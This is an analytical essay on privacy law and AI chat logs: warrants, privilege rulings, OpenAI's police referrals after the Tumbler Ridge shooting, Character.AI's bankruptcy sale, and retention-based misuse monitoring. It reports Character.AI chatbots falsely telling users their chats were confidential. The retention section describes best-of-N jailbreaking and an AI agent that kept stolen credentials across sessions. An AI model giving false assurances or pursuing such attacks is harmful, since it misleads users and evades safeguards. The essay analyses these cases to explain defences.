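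Most warrants seek the records of a named account, but this one quoted prompts and sought the identity of the user who had written them. The risk to other users was small, because the prompts were unusual and the suspect had supplied them himself. If police asked OpenAI to name everyone who had asked about a particular poison, they would also get the names of novelists, students and worried parents. Google has faced similar warrants for everyone who searched for a given address. OpenAI's policy offers some protection, since a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but a judge could still order a broader search.

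### Whether conversations with a chatbot are privileged

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a July 2025 podcast interview that people should have the same privacy with an AI as with a therapist, doctor or lawyer. He said many users already confide in ChatGPT that way, yet a court could make OpenAI produce what they wrote. In a September 2025 post, he accepted that such a privilege would need exceptions, including for threats to someone's life.

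US law has no general privilege of this kind. Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan considered a narrower claim in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work out possible defences after he learned he was under investigation. FBI agents searching his home seized devices that held about 31 documents from these sessions. His lawyers said that attorney-client privilege covered the documents, because he had given Claude information from his lawyers and later sent them the results.

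Rakoff ruled against Heppner on 10 February 2026 and explained why in an opinion a week later. Claude is not a lawyer, so Heppner's exchanges with it were not between a lawyer and client. Heppner also had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, since Claude might then have functioned like an expert assisting the lawyer.

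In his second reason, Anthropic's exception for legal demands worked against its users, because it helped prosecutors show that the conversations were not confidential. This reasoning may be too broad, since email providers have similar exceptions and courts do not usually treat a client's email to a lawyer as public for that reason.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. On the day of Rakoff's first ruling, however, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff in an employment case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. A party loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, but he regarded ChatGPT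 as a tool rather than a person to whom she had disclosed anything. In March 2026 a magistrate judge in Colorado also extended the protection to a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI, in *Morgan v. V2X*.

The decisions are partly compatible. The federal civil rules protect documents that a party prepares for a case, and someone without a lawyer has to prepare them alone. Heppner, by contrast, had lawyers and was facing criminal charges. But the judges disagreed about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling a third party, and an appeals court may have to settle that question.

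Courts or Congress could create the broader privilege that Altman wants. The Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in 1996, reasoning that treatment depends on trust. The best argument against extending it to chatbots is that therapists have training, licences and professional duties that chatbots lack. California therapists, for example, have had a duty since the 1970s to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens.

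### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. The dead included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

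OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account, which included scenarios involving gun violence, and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees saw the conversations. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended telling Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. The company's leaders disagreed, and OpenAI banned the account without contacting the police.

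Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI found the account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

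Families of the victims of a shooting in British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. They allege it overruled its safety team about a credible threat, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty to report the shooter, or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

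### How the threshold changed

Four Canadian ministers, led by the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI on 24 February. They pressed it for concrete action and asked for a direct line between the company and Canadian police. O'Leary agreed to the direct line two days later. She also promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users, periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems, and work with the government on its criteria for referrals. After Solomon later spoke with Altman, OpenAI agreed to bring Canadian mental health and legal experts into the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

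The main change to the criteria concerned evidence. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing in ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that, under the new rules, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The standard itself is worded much as before. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

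O'Leary said OpenAI worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so that work began before the shooting. The ministers' pressure therefore did not cause all of the change, but it did turn an internal practice into commitments to a government, which OpenAI would now find awkward to abandon.

OpenAI could do all of this without breaking its privacy promise. Its limits on disclosure and its promise to notify users cover requests from government agencies. When OpenAI contacts police first, it applies its own referral criteria instead. US law also lets a provider disclose conversations voluntarily if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure.

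Such referrals are now common. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In the first half of the year, police and other agencies sent it 146 requests for conversations. OpenAI did not say how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters, which countries received them or how many led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

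### When a company should call the police

The public-safety case for reporting users starts from the fact that the company may have information no one else has. OpenAI's staff could see Van Rootselaar's conversations, but her school and the police could not. Officers had visited her home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it, so if OpenAI had reported the conversations, they might have seen more significance in them than its reviewers in San Francisco did. Banning her account did nothing about any plan she had, and she opened another. Other confidential relationships also allow disclosure in cases of serious danger. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1999 that even a lawyer may disclose a client's secrets when there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group.

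The privacy case rests largely on the fact that attackers are so rare that even a careful system will make many false accusations unless its threshold is high. In an invented example, 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 100,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of those and kept every real case, the company would still report about 1,000 innocent people along with the 90 attackers.

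A false report can do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a thriller or having a breakdown. People with violent thoughts may also stop describing them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI told the FBI about his chats. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the report may have saved a child's life, but a court still needs to see the whole conversation to judge what he meant.

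On the known facts, OpenAI had a strong reason to call the police in June 2025, because trained staff had read the conversations in context and some of them thought the danger was imminent. Their judgment was a better basis for a referral than an automated flag. But this case does not justify reporting everyone who describes violence, and OpenAI has published too little about its 200 referrals for outsiders to tell how selective it is.

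Canada may replace some of this discretion with law. The federal government's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or another bill. British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code.

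A similar duty in the United States could conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by companies acting on their own. If a statute forced companies to scan chats for signs of violence, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as agents of the state and needed a warrant. The law on child abuse material reduces this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

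Canadian authorities are demanding that OpenAI disclose more information and also protect privacy better. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws in its use of personal data. British Columbia's commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT responded to Van Rootselaar, and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents it had not supplied when first asked in February. CityNews reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

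## The sale of Character.AI's chat logs in bankruptcy

A bankrupt company normally sells what it owns to pay its creditors, and an AI company's assets can include its users' conversations. On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play invented characters, including friends, lovers and therapists. Character Technologies, which runs the service, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a company's managers usually keep running it while a judge supervises how it deals with its debts. Character Technologies' managers want to sell the service, along with the chats of millions of adults, to a buyer backed by a New York investment firm. Judge Brendan Shannon had not ruled on the sale by 5 December, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

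### From the filing to the auction

The company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that at least seven families had also sued over suicides or mental health harms that they attribute to its chatbots.

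Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, but not for the app or the chats. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the rest, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder would get the website and apps, all the AI models, and users' account details, chats and advertising data for $10 million and the assumption of some liabilities (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). Shannon approved it as lead bidder on condition that the company reveal who was behind it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors.

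Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI hopes to complete the sale around 31 December.

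State attorneys general count more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belong to minors. The service has about 12 million monthly users worldwide. If each user has one account, at least roughly nine million US accounts are inactive, and their owners may never see an in-app notice about the sale.

### What Character.AI told its users

The states quote Character.AI's privacy policy against it: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The same policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if someone bought the business. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" in a filing of 27 October.

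A lawyer could reconcile the two statements. California's privacy statute, for example, generally does not treat a transfer of data as a "sale" when a buyer takes over the business itself in a bankruptcy. Few users would have read the policy that way, but the distinction may explain why the company insists that Smirks and Pangs will keep running the platform and is not a "data buyer".

According to the US Trustee, when users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered "Not without your explicit permission" and described itself as a "safe, confidential space". Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a therapist character promised consumer groups testing the service, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

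### Whether a chatbot's assurance binds the company

A chatbot cannot make a contract in its own right, but a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about claiming a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Similarly, under a 2024 Utah statute, a company accused of breaking consumer-protection law cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

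Character.AI has a better defence than Air Canada had, because it offers fiction and has warned users to treat what its characters say as made up. Nobody could hold it to a promise that a character makes as part of a story. But a user who asks who will see a chat is asking about the real service, and the company could have made its models answer with a link to the privacy policy.

Even so, the assurance is unlikely to stop the sale. Terms of use commonly provide that the written documents are the whole agreement. A user who proved the company broke its promise might get only a claim for money, paid alongside other creditors' claims. The assurance is more useful as evidence that the company misled users or that users reasonably expected confidentiality. The US Trustee quoted it when asking for an independent expert to look after information that users "would reasonably expect to be private".

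### How bankruptcy law treats a privacy promise

Congress wrote the main rule on selling personal data in bankruptcy in 2005, after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. The rule applies if a company has told individuals that it will not transfer their personal data to outsiders, and if that policy is still in effect on the day it files for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the data if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise it needs a judge's approval, which the judge can give even if the company promised never to transfer the data. The US Trustee must first appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman and the court must hold a hearing, and the judge cannot approve the sale if someone has shown that it would break another law.

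If the policy allows the transfer, the company does not have to meet these conditions. Character.AI argues that its policy does, according to the news digest *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company last revised the policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already trying to sell its assets. The rule depends on the policy in effect on the filing date, so a company that expects bankruptcy can improve its position by rewriting its policy before filing. Users who joined under earlier wording could still complain of deception, and the US Trustee wants Character.AI to put the earlier versions on record.

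An ombudsman is independent of the company and its creditors. She can advise the judge, who makes the decision, on the privacy policy, how the sale could harm or benefit users, and alternatives that would harm them less.

On 30 October Shannon encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered the appointment at the states' urging, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). On 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, who must report before the company sells any assets. The general deadline for objecting to the sale was 4 p.m. that same day (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, Character.AI, 2026), so users who met it could not have used her work.

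A judge can attach conditions to a sale, such as excluding some kinds of data, making the buyer adopt the old privacy policy, giving users time to delete their chats first, or requiring their consent to new uses. Smirks and Pangs tried to limit these choices in the contract it signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order that would transfer the chats without anyone's further consent, shield the buyer from claims over past conversations, and impose no obligations on the buyer that it had not accepted (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

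Shannon can refuse to sign such an order, though the buyer may then withdraw or pay less. The court has some room to bargain because there is a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings. But a lower price would leave less money for creditors. The two winning bids total about $52 million, including the non-cash part, and the debts exceed $50 million.

### What the states asked for

The states began with general conditions. In October, 39 of them and the District of Columbia set nine for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. The draft contract that the company offered bidders on 5 November contained none of the nine, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked Shannon to reject the proposed terms. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises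 their main demands, and Jones adds the one about AI models. They had achieved part of what they wanted by early December:

| What the states wanted | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A privacy ombudsman | Appointed on 18 November |
| Rejection of Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder | Refused, once the company had named its backer |
| No transfer of children's chats | The company says it will transfer no under-18 accounts or associated data |
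| No transfer of other sensitive chats | The company has announced no such exclusion |
| No transfer of models trained on sensitive data | The company's AI models are part of the sale |
| Conditions protecting users after the sale | The November contract had none; the company says the buyer is committed to its privacy and safety standards |

The states' largest gain is that the sale excludes minors' records. They had a strong legal argument for this, because federal law restricts companies from sharing the personal data of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so the sale may still include the records of children who gave a false age. The company has also not explained what will happen to the excluded records. It may be unable to erase all of them soon, since some could be evidence in lawsuits such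 as one by Kentucky's attorney general.

The states are also worried that a new owner could reverse a safety commitment. In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called more conservative than its competitors' in many respects, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that North Carolina's attorney general raised the concern about a reversal. Chatbot safety laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on 1 January 2027, the day after the sale is due to be completed, and may make some protections compulsory.

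### Whether a buyer has to keep the old promises

Experts and officials disagree about how far the old policy would bind the buyer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the policy would bind a buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users consented. The states object that the deal does not oblige the buyer to follow the policy or honour requests to delete data. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

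Schroeder's description is too sweeping, because a sale "free and clear" of claims, which Character.AI is seeking, protects the buyer mainly from the old company's debts and liabilities and does not let the buyer break privacy law afterwards. California's statute requires a buyer to give users prominent notice before using their data in a way materially inconsistent with the promises made when it was collected. The FTC can also treat a broken promise as deception after a change of owner. In 2014, when Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, a senior FTC official warned Facebook that WhatsApp's privacy promises to its users would still apply. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, and gave existing users a limited time to opt out of some uses. Character.AI's users would likewise depend on regulators to act, unless Shannon writes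 the promises into the sale order.

A buyer in bankruptcy can agree to keep the seller's privacy commitments, as the buyer of the genetic-testing company 23andMe did. When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million customers. Under its privacy policy, the data could be transferred in bankruptcy but would remain subject to the policy. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent. In June 2025 a judge in Missouri approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, which had agreed to honour the policy and let customers delete their data. Smirks and Pangs made no comparable commitment in its November contract.

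### Promises not to train on chats

Character.AI openly trains its models on users' interactions, so its sale does not test a promise to keep chats out of training. A buyer that kept the old policy unchanged could probably continue training on the adults' logs. The orders in the New York Times case did not override such a promise either, since they required OpenAI to keep and disclose chats but not to train on them. The greater danger is that a new owner will want to train on chats, since a court would seldom have a reason to order it.

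Bankruptcy law would give users little help in that situation. The 2005 rule applies only when a company has promised not to transfer data. If a company promised only not to train on chats, and reserved the right to transfer them in a sale, the rule would not require an ombudsman, and the court might never ask what the buyer planned to do with them. Users would have to rely on deception law and state privacy statutes.

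The rule also covers only data that people provide to get products or services for personal, family or household use, so it leaves out employees and business customers. Smalley reports that Google has offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models. Several members of Congress have objected to the deal, which was pending in October.

Business customers with a negotiated ban on training are in a stronger position. A buyer that takes over such a contract must accept the ban along with the benefits. The bankrupt company can instead abandon the contract, which leaves the customer with a claim for damages that may never be paid in full. Even then, the company can sell only the rights it has, so if the contract only let it process the customer's documents, the buyer should not acquire a right to train on them. Zero data retention also protects customers,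 because it leaves no conversations to sell.

Excluding chats from a sale does not undo any training already done on them. Character.AI's models may have been trained on chats from the children whose accounts the company is now holding back, and models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. The states therefore cite cases in which the FTC required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for example, the diet company WW had to delete models built with personal data from children under 13. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI trained on children's data unlawfully, but nobody has yet proved it.

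Jones wants Shannon to pause the sale until the court can establish how the company built its models. At the current rate of loss, a three-month pause would cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the buyer is offering in cash for the platform. A quicker check may be possible because, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Shannon could approve the sale on condition that the buyer lets an independent expert examine those records and retires any model that turns out to depend on unlawfully collected data.

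## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and customers with zero-retention contracts

Preservation orders and bankruptcy sales posed little risk to business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because the AI company held none of their conversations. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering that protection with its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it wanted to keep prompts and answers for 30 days to detect attackers. Many regulated businesses would not accept this. Within three months, without being forced by a court or regulator, Anthropic announced a system that lets eligible customers store the data themselves.

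### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated filters still check each exchange before the AI company discards it. OpenAI also promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff cannot review the content.

Customers have to qualify for zero data retention (ZDR), and it does not cover all the data they send. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, because the API is meant for storing files. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can check and report them.

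Regulated firms rely on zero data retention (ZDR) because many rules limit who may see their information, such as privileged legal papers, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. If an AI company stores such material, a bank may have to treat that company as another "trusted data vendor", notify its own customers and change its contracts with them. US hospitals need a special contract with any supplier that handles patient records. On its Enterprise plan, Anthropic extends that contract to its coding tool, Claude Code, only if the customer has ZDR or a configuration designed for health data.

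European data protection law lets a supplier store personal data for a limited time under a suitable contract, so Willing (2026) overstates the law in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* by writing that storing proprietary data violates it. Firms' confidentiality promises to their clients and the rules of their industries were probably the larger obstacles to accepting the 30-day retention rule.

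### Why Anthropic wanted the data

The rule applies to every model on Anthropic's list of Covered Models, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By November 2026 the list contained versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. One of its examples is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If a filter wrongly passes one variation in 200 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 500 has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^500). A filter that checks one prompt at a time may miss the pattern, but 500 near-copies from one account are easy to spot in a log.

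Other attacks use requests that each look innocent on their own. An OpenAI official, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In September, Anthropic described a real operation that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent in that operation delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

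Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same argument in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without keeping some record of it. The argument is sound, but it does not establish that the developer must hold that record itself, or that 30 days is the right retention period. When Anthropic defended the rule in September, it did not say how many attacks the stored logs had exposed.

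Anthropic's staff could read a logged conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof record listed every such access. The exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties still applied, and a judge could order Anthropic to preserve the logs, as Wang had ordered OpenAI to do. When customers used the models through Amazon's or Google's platforms, the cloud company kept the stored data, so a court might have to direct its order to that company.

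In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the research firm Forrester also noted with concern that the 30-day window matched one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence of a connection, because Forrester describes the order as covering access to models before their release, not access to customers' conversations.

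### Did the rule override existing contracts?

According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a request to a model covered by the rule fails with an error if it comes from a workspace with zero data retention. To get access, an administrator must select 30-day retention for that workspace and accept Section F of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms, which "supplements" the existing agreement. The change affects only later requests from that workspace. The customer's other workspaces keep zero retention, as do older Claude models. Given these steps, Forrester seems to have put it too strongly when it told its clients that the rule "overrides existing zero-retention agreements" and that using one of the new models voids such an agreement for that traffic.

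Anthropic therefore offered a new product on new terms, both of which customers could refuse, and did not start storing data it had contracted to discard. This made the change legally safer than the quiet, retroactive changes that FTC staff had warned about. A customer whose contract expressly promised ZDR on future models would have had a stronger complaint.

A firm that wanted to keep ZDR still had to do without Anthropic's most capable public model while its competitors used it. Its suppliers could also make that choice for it. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch to Fable 5 overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. A vendor that had promised its customers ZDR would then have had to renegotiate with them or break that promise.

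### How customers resisted

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It kept the rule because it believed retention was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models because of the rule, according to Willing. The restriction was awkward for Anthropic because Microsoft was also selling Fable 5 through its Foundry platform. Willing also reports that financial institutions, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models.

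These customers had a lot of bargaining power. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention on its most advanced models. Anthropic changed its policy 13 days later, on 1 September. The rule had been in force for 12 weeks by then, though a US export directive of 12 June had kept the models off the market for part of that time.

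OpenAI's announcement cannot have been the only cause. Anthropic said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had worked with more than 100 customers on the new design, which would have taken longer than two weeks. They included members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic said these customers generally understood the value of retention, but many found it difficult to use models that required it.

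The same announcement included about 20 endorsements. Wells Fargo said the system gave it "exactly what we asked for", with logs in its own environment and under its own keys. Stripe, a payments company, and Snowflake, a data company, also praised it. These customers were endorsing a replacement for Anthropic's storage of their data, so their statements are not evidence of support for the June rule. Anthropic also chose which statements to publish, and most customers could not yet use the system.

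### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's answer to the problem moves the log to the customer. The consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's technical guide in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The process works like this:

1. Automated classifiers check each prompt and answer, as they already did under ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further analysis, or the system picks it as part of a sample, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft.
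3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for patterns that no single exchange would reveal.
5. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it with its own records.

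If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot unlock a record with its key alone. OpenAI can still act on an alert, for instance by restricting the account. A customer that thinks the alert is mistaken may then choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

OpenAI began a phased release to API customers on 22 September. It offers nothing similar to people on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, whose data settings did not change.

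In another version, now called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted content on its own servers. The terms weaken OpenAI's claim to have preserved ZDR, because they let it make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after telling them in writing, and move them to Private Retention. OpenAI can do this without any suspicion of severe risk, which it needs before its staff can read flagged content. It could therefore impose storage on a customer much as Anthropic did, although it would exclude the content from human review "unless required by applicable law".

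### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system resembles OpenAI's but leaves more of the work after an alert to the customer. The customer can choose to store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, use its own encryption keys, and have only automated review. If it stores the data in its own account, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the data arrives.

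Filters still check each request as it comes in. Anthropic's automated systems also analyse a rolling window of past traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When the systems find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the case and investigates. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays within that company's environment.

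Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays for the storage. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer also becomes responsible for the alert queue, so it has to staff the review.

Enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers from 23 November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The system is still in public beta for eligible organisations and does not yet support Microsoft Foundry.

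OpenAI says it receives the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic said in its September announcement that alerts go directly to the customer, and it did not describe any signal that comes back to Anthropic. An alert sent only to the customer would not stop misuse if the customer is the attacker, or if a manager wants to hide what an employee has done. The risk is smaller when the customer is a large bank that Anthropic has already vetted. The more likely problems there are a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an agent out of control, and the bank's own security team is well placed to deal with them.

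The two companies' announcements also leave unclear how well these systems can link the parts of an attack spread across several customers. Anthropic originally argued that it had to compare data across accounts. That comparison is harder if each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys, unless the monitoring software can briefly combine the records or compare the alerts.

### What a court could still demand

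Both systems shift most of the legal exposure from the developer to the customer:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | OpenAI's Private Retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | The customer can add its own key, which OpenAI then needs | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
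| Who can read flagged content | A few approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the law requires it | The customer's staff |
| Where a court would look for content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | OpenAI for the encrypted copy, the customer for the key | The customer |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force by default | In phased release since 22 September | In OpenAI's current API terms | Public beta |

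When a customer stores conversations in its own cloud account, the retention has, as Convective puts it, "moved into a bucket you own". The customer clearly possesses the conversations, so an opponent in a lawsuit can ask for them in discovery. Once the customer expects a lawsuit, it may also have to suspend the 30-day expiry. These records would not have existed under the original form of ZDR unless the customer kept its own logs, as many large firms do.

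In return, the customer would normally receive any demand for its conversations itself and could object in court, without relying on an AI company to notify it or resist the demand. Police could still serve a warrant on the cloud company that hosts the storage, though the customer's encryption may limit what they can read.

OpenAI would have less to hand over, but a court could still order it to produce its index and alerts. If an alert showed that a company's account triggered a warning about cyberattacks on a certain day, an investigator would know where to look next. An opposing party might also argue that OpenAI still controls the conversations because its software can read them. That argument would be novel, and it would be harder to win if the customer held a key that OpenAI needs for access.

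### What gave way

The 30-day rule is still the default for all six Covered Models, so headlines about Anthropic "dropping" the requirement were exaggerated. Customers who move to the new system introduced in September must still accept monitoring across requests, but, as The Stack accurately reported, they control how and where the data is stored. Anthropic no longer holds those customers' logs, and its staff can no longer read their flagged conversations.

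Anthropic made a larger concession for the months before the new system was ready. From September, it offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on the Fable models, with no stored data to analyse. In August it had called retention essential, so either it had overstated the need or it accepted a known gap in its defences for commercial reasons. It did reduce the risk by limiting the offer. According to its current terms, the arrangement is temporary, covers customers' own internal applications, leaves the filters on individual requests in place and can be withdrawn in response to misuse. The offer did not include Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

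Customers had no legal power to change the rule, but they could make it very expensive to keep. In that sense they overrode a safety commitment, and the outcome was better than either side's starting position. Anthropic's first rule sacrificed customers' privacy to protect the public, and plain zero data retention (ZDR) did the reverse. The new design preserves much of both privacy and public protection if the automated monitoring works and customers act on their alerts, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether either condition holds.

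As with OpenAI's preservation order, customers with large contracts and bargaining power got the strongest privacy protection. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models, according to PYMNTS.

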